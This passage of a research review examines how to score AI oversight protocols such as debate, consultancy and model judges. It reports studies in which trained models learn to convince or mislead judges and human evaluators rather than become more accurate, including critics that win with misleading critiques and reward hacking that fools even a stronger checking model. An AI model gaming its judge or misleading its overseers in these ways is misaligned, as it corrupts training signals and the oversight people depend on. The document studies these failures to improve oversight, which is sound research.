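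This is a good reason never to count a rise in confidence as progress. Confidence is still worth scoring, because the Brier and log scores reward it only when the verdict is right. A study that recorded only verdicts would have missed the harm that consultancy did here, since the fall in accuracy was small enough to be due to chance.

The confidence scale itself adds noise. Carro and colleagues defined 0 as "not at all confident" and 100 as "extremely confident", and Rahman and colleagues classed anything up to 40 as low confidence, so neither scale is quite a probability. On a question with two answers, someone who thought their choice was 30% likely to be right should have chosen the other one. People who report 30 presumably mean that they are unsure, but if 30 is scored as a probability, they get a better Brier score when they are wrong than when they are right. Asking for a probability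 for each answer, as Michael and colleagues did, avoids this problem.

Even noisy confidence scores can help researchers decide which verdicts to trust. Selective accuracy is the accuracy of the verdicts that remain after researchers discard those below a confidence threshold, and coverage is the share that remains. Carro and colleagues pooled judgments from their debate and deliberation conditions and found that 61.3% were right. Accuracy was 74.0% among judgments with a confidence of at least 75, and 75.0% at a threshold of 85, where coverage was 27.6%.

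The judgments discarded at that threshold must have been right about 56% of the time, so confidence did separate better verdicts from worse ones. If experts who never made mistakes reviewed all the discarded judgments, overall accuracy would be 93%, compared with 89% if they reviewed the same number of judgments chosen at random. The filter therefore adds about 4 points, and experts would still have to review nearly three quarters of the judgments. The highly confident judges were still wrong a quarter of the time, which is too often for any use in which mistakes are serious.

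Confidence helped less when used to weight votes. Carro and colleagues formed 72 groups of three people who had read the same debate, and the majority verdict was right in 62.5% of groups. Giving more weight to confident members raised this to 65.3%, a difference of two groups.

### Training a calibrated model judge

When the judge is a model, researchers can train it to give better probabilities. The best-of-N experiments showed that this was needed. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael says the judge in those experiments believed the lone consultant "like, 90 percent of the time". If the consultant is wrong half the time, such a judge can be right on at most 60% of questions.

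Arnesen and colleagues found that their judge, GPT-4-Turbo, agreed with the consultant 72% of the time even before they had trained the consultant to persuade. The judge was also overconfident when they asked it to write out probabilities. They therefore trained it on 851 debate transcripts and 760 consultancy transcripts from earlier experiments, using the human judges' verdicts and confidence as labels. About 10% of these labels favored the wrong side because the human judges had made mistakes. The researchers used the probability the trained model assigned to each debater's name when it named the winner, rather than the percentage it wrote. Before training, these probabilities had clustered near 0 and 1. The trained judge was more accurate and better calibrated on new transcripts of both debates and consultancies.

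Debate still had an advantage with this judge, so gullibility can't explain all of consultancy's poor results. The judge's probabilities also helped improve accuracy. The judge was right 68% of the time when it heard one consultant, and 72% of the time when the researchers ran a consultancy for each answer and averaged its probabilities. Averaging cancelled out any general tendency to believe or distrust the speaker. Verdicts without probabilities would have produced a tie whenever the judge believed both consultants.

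This judge believed consultants about half the time, which is appropriate only when consultants are right half the time. If it oversaw a model that was right on 90% of questions, it would reject far too many correct answers. A judge's calibration is specific to the model and questions it was tested on, so researchers need to check it again whenever either changes.

### Feeling careful and being careful

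Stated confidence might still be a poor guide to whether someone has checked a model's work. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026) separates three things that are easy to confuse in studies of oversight. Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully people think they checked. Behavioral oversight is what they did to check, such as reading the code or running extra tests. Effective oversight is whether they found and fixed the problem.

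In the study, 36 programmers completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent while smart glasses tracked their gaze and a watch recorded physiological signals. In two of the tasks, the agent's code passed the supplied checks but contained a hidden defect. For example, a billing program ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. The recordings and logs covered 71 attempts at these two tasks.

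| Stage reached in Dissanayake and colleagues' study | Attempts |
| --- | ---: |
| Did any checking beyond the required test | 65 of 71 |
| Checked something relevant to the requirements | 40 of 71 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 of 71 |
| Recognized the defect from that evidence | 30 of 71 |
| Fixed the defect (two by other routes) | 28 of 71 |

The programmers' behavior was therefore a poor guide to their results. Nearly everyone checked something, but many only reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its own code. In five attempts, the programmer obtained the decisive evidence but misread it.

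Confidence was even less informative. Participants rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 (79%) of the 43 attempts that missed the defect. After three tasks, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their solutions had done. In the second round, participants fixed 51% of defects, up from 28%, but they were no better at knowing when they had failed, and their average confidence hardly changed, from 4.17 to 4.09.

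The sensors did not provide a substitute for self-report. Across all participants, those who fixed a defect moved their eyes less often. But the 16 people who fixed one defect and missed the other had more fixations (moments when the gaze rests on one point) in the successful attempt. The physiological signals did not distinguish success from failure. Successful attempts did take longer, at 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8 for the others, though some of the extra time must have gone into repairing a defect after finding it.

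One kind of self-report, participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked, did track results. The same 16 people rated themselves 0.93 points higher on the task where they fixed the defect than on the one where they didn't. Comparing ratings between people was much less informative, because they used the scale differently. The experiment was small, and the defects varied greatly in difficulty (participants fixed one of them in only 8% of attempts). But if the result holds up, a rating well below a reviewer's own usual level would be a better reason for a developer to ask for a second opinion than a rating below a cut-off applied to every reviewer.

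## The case for scoring what training against the judge produces

Most of the scores so far measure a judge on answers that models already give, but training on the judge's verdicts changes those answers. A judge may be accurate today only because the model rarely makes the mistakes that the judge would miss. Training then rewards the model whenever it makes one of them. The direct way to test whether a protocol is fit for training is to train a model with it, then score how often the trained model is right and how accurate the judge remained during training. Arnesen and colleagues trained debaters, but they assigned each one an answer to defend and scored the judge, so their experiment can't show whether training improves the answers a model would choose for itself.

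The invented experiment shows why a judge's mistakes matter more once training starts. The judge who sees only the answer accepts 90% of correct answers and 70% of wrong ones. The model is right on 70% of the questions, so it earns a reward 84% of the time. If it learned to solve 10 more questions in every 100, that rate would rise by 2 points, to 86%. If it solved no more questions but made its wrong answers convincing enough for the judge to accept 90% of them, the rate would rise by 6 points, to 90%.

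A rising reward is therefore ambiguous, since the model may be getting better at the task or better at convincing the judge. If true accuracy falls while the reward rises, the model must be getting better at convincing the judge, because a judge who still accepted correct and wrong answers at the old rates would have given the less accurate model a lower reward. This combination is the usual sign of reward hacking.

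### Debate training with hidden answers

Kenton and colleagues looked for this pattern in their 2026 study of reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a model instead of a person supplies the reward. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights never changed. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for high-school students, and neither the model nor the judge saw the correct answers. At first the model solved slightly fewer problems than the judge could solve itself, but after a little training it solved more.

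In one-player training, the model writes a solution and the judge votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct. The model's reward is the share of votes in its favor. In debate training, the same model also plays a critic, which argues against the solution before the judge votes. If six of the eight votes accept the solution, the solver earns 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

On problems held out of training, Kenton and colleagues tracked the reward, the share of solutions with the right final answer, and the agreement between the judge's verdicts and the truth. They measured this agreement with the Matthews correlation, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for verdicts unrelated to the truth.

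| Curve in Kenton and colleagues' experiment | One-player training | Debate training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward from the judge | Keeps rising | Rises less |
| Agreement of verdicts with the truth | Falls steadily | Stays stable for much longer |
| True accuracy | Peaks early, then falls | Peaks later and slightly higher, then holds |

The difference between the two peaks is the 2 points behind the 45% figure discussed earlier. For a developer with an answer key, debate is hardly worth the trouble, because they could stop one-player training at its peak and lose very little. But a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy peaks, because they see only the reward, which is still rising when accuracy starts to fall. On such tasks, the benefit of a method whose accuracy stays at its peak is much larger than 2 points.

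Testing on new problems, the usual check for overfitting, doesn't catch this kind of failure. When the judge supplied the reward, the model's reward on held-out problems stayed close to its reward on the training problems. The gap was much larger when the true answers supplied the reward, and larger still when the researchers trained on only a fifth of the problems. They conclude that skill at convincing a judge generalizes more easily than skill at solving mathematics, because a judge's weaknesses may be the same from one problem to the next. If so, training on even a few problems where the judge is easily fooled could teach the model to fool it on many others.

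Accuracy may also have held up under debate because the model was learning more slowly and so needed longer to start fooling the judge. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep two-player training stable, and only half of each batch trained the model to solve problems. The curves are some evidence against this explanation, since accuracy under debate and the balance between solver and critic both leveled off about 40% of the way through training and stayed level. A one-player run at the lower learning rate would be a better test.

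The researchers also weakened the judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. The judge's agreement with the truth then declined most in one-player training, less with a critic, and least when the solver could also reply to the critic. Training with the weakened judge and that extra turn produced a model nearly as accurate as the one from ordinary debate with the normal judge. The weakened judge's agreement with the truth started lower but declined at about the same rate. Kenton and colleagues suggest that how fast a judge's agreement declines may matter more than where it starts. Testing the judge only once, before training, cannot show how fast it declines.

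In another test, they instructed the solver to give wrong answers. Accuracy began much lower but recovered to a similar peak, because correct answers still earned more reward than wrong ones. As they acknowledge, this is a mild test, since a model following an instruction is easier to retrain than one that has learned to deceive.

### Limiting the critic

These results depended on a word limit for the critic. In early trials without one, critiques grew much longer, the critic won almost every debate, and the solver's accuracy collapsed. Kenton and colleagues then tried limits of 50, 100 and 150 words, with a penalty for going over, and all three gave similar results. They think debate training with current models will probably, by default, teach the critic to mislead the judge. The limit also has a drawback, because some real errors take more than 150 words to explain.

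Even with the limit, many critiques were misleading. In an account of the project, the researchers argue that this is acceptable because the critic's job is to attack the solution as hard as it can, fairly or not, and they keep only the solver's first answer after training. The accuracy of that answer is therefore a sensible main score. But the solver and critic are the same model, so the training also rewards that model for unfair criticism whenever it works. Its accuracy in mathematics wouldn't show whether the habit carries over to other tasks.

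A concurrent study of debate training, which Kenton and colleagues compare with their own, found that the solver became more accurate while the critic increasingly exploited the judge. By the end, the judge was rejecting many correct solutions. The solver could still improve because training compares several attempts at the same problem, so a correct solution that wins few votes is reinforced if the wrong ones win even fewer. The training would have looked like a success or a failure depending on whether the study reported only the solver's accuracy or only the judge's.

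Kenton and colleagues attribute the different results partly to the tasks. The other study used easier problems, most of which the model could already solve, and limited how long the model could reason. It also reported only one training run for each set-up, so the studies may disagree less than they appear to.

### After training, people miss more errors

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) provides the best-known evidence that people can become worse judges in the same way. The researchers trained one small model to answer questions about stories and another to write programs. People judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which. Thirty-five people with experience of reading tasks had three minutes for each story question, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes for each program. For the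 story questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on judgments of similar answers and the other on general preferences between chatbot replies.

| Change after training in Wen and colleagues' study | Stories, task-specific reward | Stories, general reward | Programs |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Outputs that people approved | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Judgments that were wrong | 42.9% to 58.5% | 40.8% to 48.2% | 31.3% to 45.7% |
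| Wrong outputs that people accepted | 41.0% to 65.1% | 46.7% to 70.2% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

True correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. The last row covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase in false positives does not come from a change in which questions it failed. The evaluators had not become lazier either, since they used the full three minutes on the stories both times and spent slightly longer on the programs from the trained model.

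Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, dispute what these numbers mean. They examined the code and found that neither reward model for the story questions could see the story. The model in training saw only the beginning, and in roughly 87% of cases this wasn't enough to answer the question. If a model can't find the right answer and its reward doesn't depend on finding it, it can learn little except how to sound right. About a third of the programming problems were also cut short. The original study's first author told them that the reward models' limited information was intended, because human judges in earlier work hadn't seen the whole story either. But those judges had other help, such as an opposing debater.

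Chandna and colleagues reran the story task with the general reward, using a newer model, letting it reason first, and showing the full story to both the model and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% instead of staying flat. When they again left out part of the story and kept their other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, but the reward no longer rose at the expense of accuracy. The original pattern therefore seems fragile. However, they did not repeat the human evaluation, and they reran only one of the three settings.

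The human results still show that a model trained on a poor reward can become much harder for people to check, but they are weak evidence about how often this happens when developers give the reward model the information it needs. The dispute also shows that flat accuracy is hard to interpret by itself. It counts against a judge only if the model could have improved with a better reward, and training the same model on the true answers tests whether it could have.

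### Putting a number on reward hacking

A simple measure of hacking is the gap between the share of answers the judge accepts and the share that are correct. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) used it to study a model trained on grade-school mathematics problems with its own verdicts as the reward. The share of answers the model accepted rose from 72% to 94% while its accuracy stayed at about 20%, so the gap grew to 74 points. When Zhou used the true answers as the reward instead, the gap did not grow and accuracy rose by 3 points.

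The gap can never be larger than the share of answers that are wrong. Zhou kept accuracy low on purpose by preventing the model from reasoning before it answered. With reasoning allowed, accuracy was between 76% and 88%, and the gap was about 9 to 13 points. A small gap may therefore mean that the judge is robust, or only that the model makes few mistakes. False rejections can also offset false positives and shrink the gap. In the invented experiment, the judge with the critique accepts 731 answers when 700 are correct, a gap of just 3 points, even though it accepts half of the wrong answers.

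Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, avoids both problems by looking only at wrong answers:

fooled fraction = (false-positive rate now − false-positive rate at the start) / (1 − false-positive rate at the start)

If a judge accepts 20% of wrong answers at the start of training and 60% later, the fooled fraction is 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5, meaning the acceptance rate has risen half of the way from 20% to 100%. Wang measures the pace of hacking by how many training steps the fraction takes to reach 0.3 or 0.5, and the depth by its average over steps 101 to 150.

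Wang tested whether hacking depends on the judge itself or on the gap in ability between the judge and the model. The experiments trained two small Qwen models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on grade-school problems. In nearly all of the 12 pairings of model and judge, the judge was at least as large as the model. In the main comparison, the judge with the larger lead over its model reached a fooled fraction of 0.5 about 3.5 times sooner. It should have taken longer if the ability gap determined how quickly the judge was fooled.

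Judges that were more skilled before training were fooled less deeply (a rank correlation of −0.69, 95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). Wang measured this skill by AUC, the probability that the judge gives a randomly chosen correct answer a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Twelve pairings are too few to separate this explanation statistically from the ability gap. The study also provides little evidence about models that are clearly stronger than their judges, the case that matters most for oversight, because the one judge that was smaller than its model solved the problems about equally well.

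None of the 12 pairings raised average accuracy on 200 new problems by more than 4 points. With one judge, a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model, the smaller model's accuracy fell from 33% to 2%. Training on the true answers raised the larger model's accuracy by 5.4 points, so the judges are a fair explanation for its failure to improve when trained against them. The smaller model did not detectably improve even with the true answers, so this comparison doesn't show whether the judges kept it from improving.

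Wang's results also depend on how accuracy is measured. During training, models choose words partly at random, so their answers vary. The accuracy of these varied answers often rose considerably, in one case from 23% to 47%, but accuracy hardly changed when the models always chose the most likely next word. In the pairings Wang checked, training had mostly made the varied answers more like the answer the model already favored. Someone who saw only the accuracy of the training samples would have wrongly concluded that the models had become better at mathematics.

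### Selecting answers instead of training

Best-of-N sampling, which earlier debate studies used to make arguments more persuasive, can also imitate training against the judge. Researchers sample several answers and check whether the judge's favorite is more likely to be correct than one chosen at random. Zhou found the same pattern with this method as with training. When a judge chose among up to 16 programs for each problem, the programs' true success rate rose only from 27% to 29%, while the gap between that rate and the judge's approval grew from 20 to 59 points.

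Arcadia Alignment, a research group, extended the method to debate in 2026. For each question, the group generated 50 solutions, 50 critiques of every solution and 20 replies to every critique. After each exchange, a weaker model gave the probability that the solution was correct. The group could then apply selection to the solver, the critic or both and measure how accuracy changed, without training any model. It used Claude Sonnet 4.6 for the debaters and 28 questions on programming, formal proofs and abstract puzzles.

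Without a critic, selection raised accuracy by about 20 points on the puzzles but lowered it on the programming questions, even as the judge's approval rose. Adding a critic reduced this problem in programming and formal proofs. Letting the solver reply helped further on programming and puzzles but hurt on the proofs. Selecting the most effective critiques instead of using ordinary ones made no detectable difference.

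This last finding bears on the original idea of debate, in which both sides improve together. Kenton and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion from preliminary training runs. A model trained with a frozen critic did no better than in one-player training, so they concluded that the critic has to learn along with the solver. The two findings may be compatible, because picking the best of ten or twenty solutions puts much less pressure on a critic than thousands of training updates do. The critic may need to improve only when the solver has learned to get past it. Arcadia Alignment also considers this possibility, and notes that its estimates were too noisy to detect a small benefit from better critiques.

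Selection has further limits as a substitute for training. It can only choose among answers that the model already produces, whereas training can make a rare behavior common. It also treats each question separately, so it can't discover a strategy that pleases the judge on every question. The held-out rewards in Kenton and colleagues' experiment suggest that such a strategy exists. Arcadia Alignment therefore treats success in its test as necessary but not sufficient for success in training. Selection can also be expensive. With all three turns, a question required over 52,000 calls to the debating model and cost about $500.

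### The case against relying on training runs

The most obvious objection to training against the judge is the amount of compute it takes. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used 64 graphics processors for about 120 hours to train one model with a judge that reasons before scoring, with half of the processors running the judge. Chandna and colleagues needed eight processors for about three days per run and could do only one run at a time, which is partly why they left out a comparison that would have helped explain their result. Testing a judge on saved answers takes far less compute, so researchers can repeat the test across many judges, protocols and subjects.

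The results also vary from run to run. Zhou ran the self-judging experiment five times with a Gemma model, changing only the random seed. In three runs, the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted rose from 54% to between 75% and 82%. In the other two, it didn't rise. Someone who ran the experiment only once would have had a 40% chance of concluding that the judge was safe. In one of Wang's pairings, the fooled fraction reached 0.5 at steps 51, 88 and 90 in three runs and had not reached it by step 150 in the fourth.

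A training result also reflects how well the researchers tuned the run. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, debate would have looked like a failure without the word limit, and perhaps without the lower learning rate. When a protocol fails in training, it can be hard to tell whether the incentives or the settings were wrong. When it succeeds, the comparison may be unfair if the alternatives got less attention. Kenton and colleagues did try two ways of improving one-player training, asking the judge to choose between pairs of solutions and making the model write in short numbered steps. Both did worse than the ordinary version. But their four debate runs were not exact repeats, since three used different word limits and the fourth used different instructions for the critic.

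The most serious limitation is that scoring the trained model requires known answers. Open-ended research, for example, has no answer key and no agreed way of writing one. Much of the evidence therefore comes from mathematics, where a computer can check the final answer, but even there a model can get the right answer by faulty reasoning.

Kenton and colleagues suggest using a more powerful model, which takes no part in training, as a stand-in for the truth on such tasks. Liu and colleagues tried something similar, treating gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, as the final authority on the quality of replies to general requests. They trained smaller judges to imitate its scores, then trained other models to score well with those judges. Some of the resulting models also scored very highly with gpt-oss-120b, so reward and apparent quality rose together, with no sign of hacking. But when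 the researchers read the replies, they found that the models had learned to mislead gpt-oss-120b as well. One of these models, with only 8 billion parameters, won about 90% of comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash on a creative-writing benchmark judged by another model. If the final check can be fooled in the same way as the training judge, scoring the outcome of training gives false reassurance.

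### Can cheaper scores predict the outcome?

Training runs would be less necessary if a judge's score on a fixed set of answers predicted what training would produce. Liu and colleagues tested this by comparing judges that reason before scoring with judges that score immediately. After both kinds were trained to imitate the final authority, they agreed with it almost equally well on 738 saved examples. But when models were trained against the immediate judges, the final authority soon began to rate them lower while their rewards kept rising. Models trained against the reasoning judges kept earning higher ratings from the final authority, though by the misleading means just described. The results on the saved examples predicted neither failure.

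Wang's correlation between starting AUC and the depth of hacking is more encouraging. Within each of the three model families tested, the larger judge was also fooled less deeply. But size predicted little across families. Among judges with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the fooled fraction reached 0.37 for Qwen, 0.67 for Llama and 0.85 for OLMo. Their starting AUCs of 0.89, 0.84 and 0.83 ranked them correctly but were a poor guide to how much their fooled fractions would differ.

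Wang also searched for a better predictor. The best of eight candidates had a correlation of 0.95 with the depth of hacking in the first eight pairings, compared with 0.76 for AUC. Wang committed to this predictor before testing it on three new judges. It put one pair in the wrong order, while AUC ranked all three correctly. The test shows how easily a predictor can look excellent on the data used to select it, but it doesn't establish that AUC is a good predictor, because a random ranking of three judges would be perfect one time in six.

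For debate, Elasky and colleagues found that a critic improved a judge's verdicts only if the critic was better at telling correct answers from wrong ones than a judge who had read just the opening argument. The judge's ability to solve the problems did not predict where debate would help. Comparing the critic's accuracy with the judge's is a useful check before a training run, but their experiment did not include training, and a critic that can recognize the truth may still fail to convince the judge of it. When Kenton and colleagues trained a critic on the true answers, it learned to classify solutions well but was slow to learn to persuade the frozen judge of the correct verdict.

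## Which of the judge's mistakes should count

Accuracy counts false positives and false negatives equally, although false positives do more damage in training. A judge who accepts every answer also gets the same accuracy as the model that wrote the answers. Scores that treat correct and wrong answers as separate groups can reverse accuracy's ranking of two protocols.

### Four scores for the same verdicts

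Let a be the number of correct answers that the judge accepts and b the number it rejects. Let c be the number of wrong answers that the judge accepts and d the number it rejects. Then

balanced accuracy = ½ × (a / (a + b) + d / (c + d))

Youden's J = a / (a + b) − c / (c + d)

macro-F1 = ½ × (2a / (2a + b + c) + 2d / (2d + b + c))

Matthews correlation = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d))

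Balanced accuracy is the average of the judge's accuracy on correct answers and its accuracy on wrong answers. It equals the accuracy the judge would have if half of the answers were wrong. Youden's J is twice the balanced accuracy minus one, so it gives the same information on a different scale. A judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth has a balanced accuracy of 50% and a J of 0.

Macro-F1 averages two F1 scores, one for correct answers and one for wrong answers. For wrong answers, precision is the share of the judge's rejections that are justified, and recall is the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either is low. The Matthews correlation is the ordinary correlation between verdict and truth when both are coded as 0 or 1. Kenton and colleagues used it to track their judge during training.

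| Invented condition | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Youden's J | Macro-F1 | Matthews correlation |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Judge, answer only | 72.0% | 60.0% | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Judge, answer and explanation | 73.8% | 57.0% | 0.14 | 0.55 | 0.29 |
| Judge, answer and critique | 73.1% | 66.5% | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.34 |

The explanation ranks first by accuracy, second by the Matthews correlation and last by the other three scores. The expert scores 92% on both accuracy and balanced accuracy, but the share of the expert gap closed (PGR) differs between the two. Switching from accuracy to balanced accuracy lowers the explanation's PGR from 9% to about −9% and raises the critique's from 5.5% to 20%.

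The scores conflict because they weight the two kinds of mistake differently. The model gets 700 questions right and 300 wrong, so one false positive lowers balanced accuracy as much as 2.3 false negatives do. The explanation prevents 63 false negatives, which raises balanced accuracy by 4.5 points, but it adds 45 false positives, which lower it by 7.5 points.

The explanation makes the judge's rejections more reliable, which the Matthews correlation takes into account and balanced accuracy does not. With the explanation, the judge rejects only 52 answers, and 45 of them (87%) are wrong. With the answer alone, it rejects 160, and 90 of them (56%) are wrong. This difference would matter to a developer who pays experts to review every rejected answer. It matters much less to one who trains a model on the verdicts, because the model is still rewarded for the 255 wrong answers that the judge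 accepts with the explanation.

### What each score assumes

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, argue for Youden's J, or equivalently balanced accuracy, when researchers choose a judge to compare models. A short calculation shows why. If a judge accepts wrong answers at a fixed rate and correct answers at another fixed rate, then

share of answers accepted = false-positive rate + J × the model's accuracy

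If one model is 10 points more accurate than another, the judge's acceptance rates for the two will differ by 2 points with the answer alone, 1.4 with the explanation and 3.3 with the critique. The larger J is, the more clearly the verdicts separate a better model from a worse one. J is also the advantage of being correct, which was used earlier to measure the model's incentive, so it suits training as well as comparison.

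Collot and colleagues also object that F1 depends on which class researchers call positive. In the invented experiment, the explanation has the highest F1 of the three conditions when correct answers are the positive class (0.84), and the lowest when wrong answers are (0.26). Macro-F1 averages the two scores, so researchers don't have to choose, but it still changes with the proportion of correct answers. If the model were right on 90% of the questions and the judge's acceptance rates stayed the same, balanced accuracy would not change, but macro-F1 would be 0.59 for the answer alone, 0.60 for the explanation and 0.61 for the critique. The critique's large lead would nearly disappear, and the explanation would move ahead of the answer alone.

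Balanced accuracy also has a weakness, because the model's accuracy, rather than an estimate of harm, determines how much weight a false positive gets. A false positive counts 2.3 times as much as a false negative when the model is 70% accurate, and 19 times as much when it is 95% accurate. A developer may have no reason to want these ratios.

The alternative is to state the ratio openly. If a false positive does r times as much harm as a false negative, the total harm is 119 + 150r with the critique and 7 + 255r with the explanation. The critique is better whenever r is above 1.07, so someone who thinks false positives are even slightly worse than false negatives should prefer it here, without having to settle which of the four scores is best. The explanation is worse than no help once r passes 1.4. Real comparisons will often be less clear, but with a break-even ratio readers can see how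 much worse they would have to consider one kind of error for the ranking to change.

### A reversal in three months

In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako scored debate by accuracy and found it worse than consultancy in most settings. In a second study that May, they and Goyal scored debate by macro-F1 and found large gains. The change of score might seem to explain the better result.

| | February 2026 | May 2026 |
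| --- | --- | --- |
| Main score | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
| Stronger model and judge | GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano; Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B | Five pairs, including Opus 4.6 and 4.5, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash |
| Tasks | BigCodeBench+ (programming), ARC-AGI (puzzles) | CodeContests+ (programming), ARC-AGI-2 (harder puzzles) |
| Solutions before the judge | One or two | One |
| Debate against consultancy | Worse in 11 of 16 conditions, level in 4, better in 1 | Better on 3 of 5 pairs, no detectable difference on 2 |

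In both studies, models wrote their own solutions instead of defending assigned ones. The 16 conditions in February came from combining two sets of tasks, two pairs of models, one or two solutions, and two ways of producing speeches (taking the first one, or the best of four). When there were two solutions, the judge could accept both, one or neither.

The worst result came from the GPT-5 models on programming tasks with two solutions. The judge accepted 30% of wrong solutions when it saw no arguments, 39% after two consultancies and 90% after a debate. When both solutions were wrong, it was right 62% of the time with consultancy and 11% with debate. Consultancy changed only 4.6% of the verdicts the judge gave after seeing the solutions alone. Debate changed 21%, about three quarters of them for the worse. Elasky and Nakasako thought two confident debaters answering each other's objections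 gave the judge the impression that one of them had to be right.

In the May study, Elasky and colleagues reported macro-F1 gains of 14.0 points for a Qwen3.5 pair on programming, and of 14.0 and 15.7 points for the Gemini and Opus pairs on puzzles. The Qwen gain fell to 7.3 points with a simpler judge prompt, and it also shrank when a stronger model replaced the judge. The researchers had switched to macro-F1 because the share of correct answers varied between settings and consultancy makes judges more inclined to agree. They argued that accuracy would reward a judge that defaulted to one verdict.

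The new score does not explain the reversal. In the February setting with the 90% false-positive rate, a score that gave more weight to false positives would probably have made debate look even worse. Even if the judge had accepted every correct solution after a debate, its balanced accuracy would have been only (100% + 10%) / 2 = 55%. With consultancy, the judge would have exceeded 55% by accepting only half of the correct solutions. The three pairs that gained in macro-F1 in May also gained between 7.6 and 10.9 points in accuracy, the old score.

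The protocol also changed, which may explain part of the difference. Elasky and colleagues dropped debates between two solutions because the debaters had little reason to engage with each other when the judge scored each one only on its own answer. But the February results were poor even with one solution. Debate was significantly worse in five of those eight conditions, with two draws and one win, compared with six losses in the eight conditions with two solutions.

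That makes the models and tasks the more likely explanation. Qwen3-4B, the only judge to appear in both studies, did not detectably benefit from debate in May either, although the experiment could have missed a gain of less than about 5 points. The successful pairs had much more capable judges. Still, no experiment changed one factor at a time between the two studies, so each factor's contribution is a guess.

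### When the answer key is wrong

The researchers later offered faults in the programming benchmark as another explanation for the 90%. Their automated check of all 1,140 tasks in the original BigCodeBench flagged problems in 646. One task asked for a series of dates that included both the first and the last day. From January 1 to January 10 that makes ten dates, but the test required nine. Both debaters wrote programs that returned ten, and the judge accepted them. Because the programs failed the test, the judge's decision counted as a false positive, even though it had followed the instructions correctly.

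Cases like this must have inflated the false-positive rate, but they leave much of the difference between the protocols unexplained. The consultancies were scored with the same tests, and their false-positive rate was 39%. Elasky and Nakasako had also cleaned the benchmark once before the February experiments. Their first explanation, that debate made the judge too willing to believe someone, may well also be right. The main experiments in May used other tasks, so they could not distinguish between the two explanations.

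The episode shows that errors in the answer key can distort class-sensitive scores more than they distort accuracy. Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 questions right, and the key wrongly marks 5% of those 900 answers as incorrect. The key then marks 145 answers wrong, 45 of which are right. A perfect judge would still score 95.5% on accuracy, but it would appear to have a false-positive rate of 31% and a balanced accuracy of 84.5%. As the model improves, errors in the key account for a larger share of its apparent mistakes. A study that reports class-sensitive scores should therefore have someone check a sample of the "wrong" answers that the judge accepted.

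### Does macro-F1 favor debate?

In June, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal added mathematics problems to the results in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, bringing the total to five gains in eight comparisons. In a comment on the post, Julian Michael objected to the use of macro-F1 as the score. Judges accept answers more often in consultancy than in debate, and macro-F1 is higher when verdicts are more balanced, even if the judge is only guessing. In Michael's example, a judge guesses at random, accepting 50% of answers in debate and 90% in consultancy. According to the comment, the judge's F1 would be 0.5 in debate and 0.18 in consultancy, so debate would look far better even though the judge knew nothing in either setting.

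The objection is right in principle, but the figure of 0.18 is too low. If half of 100 answers are correct, a judge that accepts 90% at random will, on average, accept 45 correct and 45 wrong answers and reject five of each. Its F1 is 90 / 140 = 0.64 for correct answers and 10 / 60 = 0.17 for wrong ones, so its macro-F1 is about 0.40. The 0.18 is instead the harmonic mean of 90% and 10%, the shares of correct answers accepted and wrong answers rejected. The balanced guesser's unearned advantage is therefore 0.10, not 0.32, which still matters in a field where gains of a few points are common.

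In reply, Elasky and colleagues calculated the macro-F1 of a judge that accepts answers at random, at the same rate as the real judge. For the stronger Qwen pair on programming problems, where 73.7% of solutions were correct, the real judge accepted 79.0% of solutions in debate and 86.4% in consultancy. Random judges with those acceptance rates would score 0.498 and 0.487. The difference in acceptance rates thus explains about 1 point of the 14-point gap in macro-F1.

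The correction can be larger. In the invented experiment, random judges with the same acceptance rates would have a macro-F1 of 0.50 for the critique and 0.45 for the explanation. That difference accounts for 0.05 of the critique's 0.12 lead. Youden's J needs no such correction, because it is 0 for a random judge, whatever share of answers the judge accepts. Elasky and colleagues recalculated their results with J and found significant gains in the same five comparisons.

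They also gave the plain accuracy figures that Michael had asked for.

| Gain from debate over consultancy, in points | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
| --- | ---: | ---: |
| Puzzles, Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | +10.8 | +14.0 |
| Puzzles, Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | +10.9 | +13.1 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | +2.5 | +6.3 |
| Mathematics, gpt-oss-120B and 20B | +5.0 | +5.8 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | +1.5 (not significant) | +2.3 (not significant) |
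| Programming, Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | +7.6 | +14.3 |
| Programming, gpt-oss-120B and 20B | +1.3 (not significant) | +1.1 (not significant) |
| Programming, Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | +0.6 (not significant) | −0.7 (not significant) |

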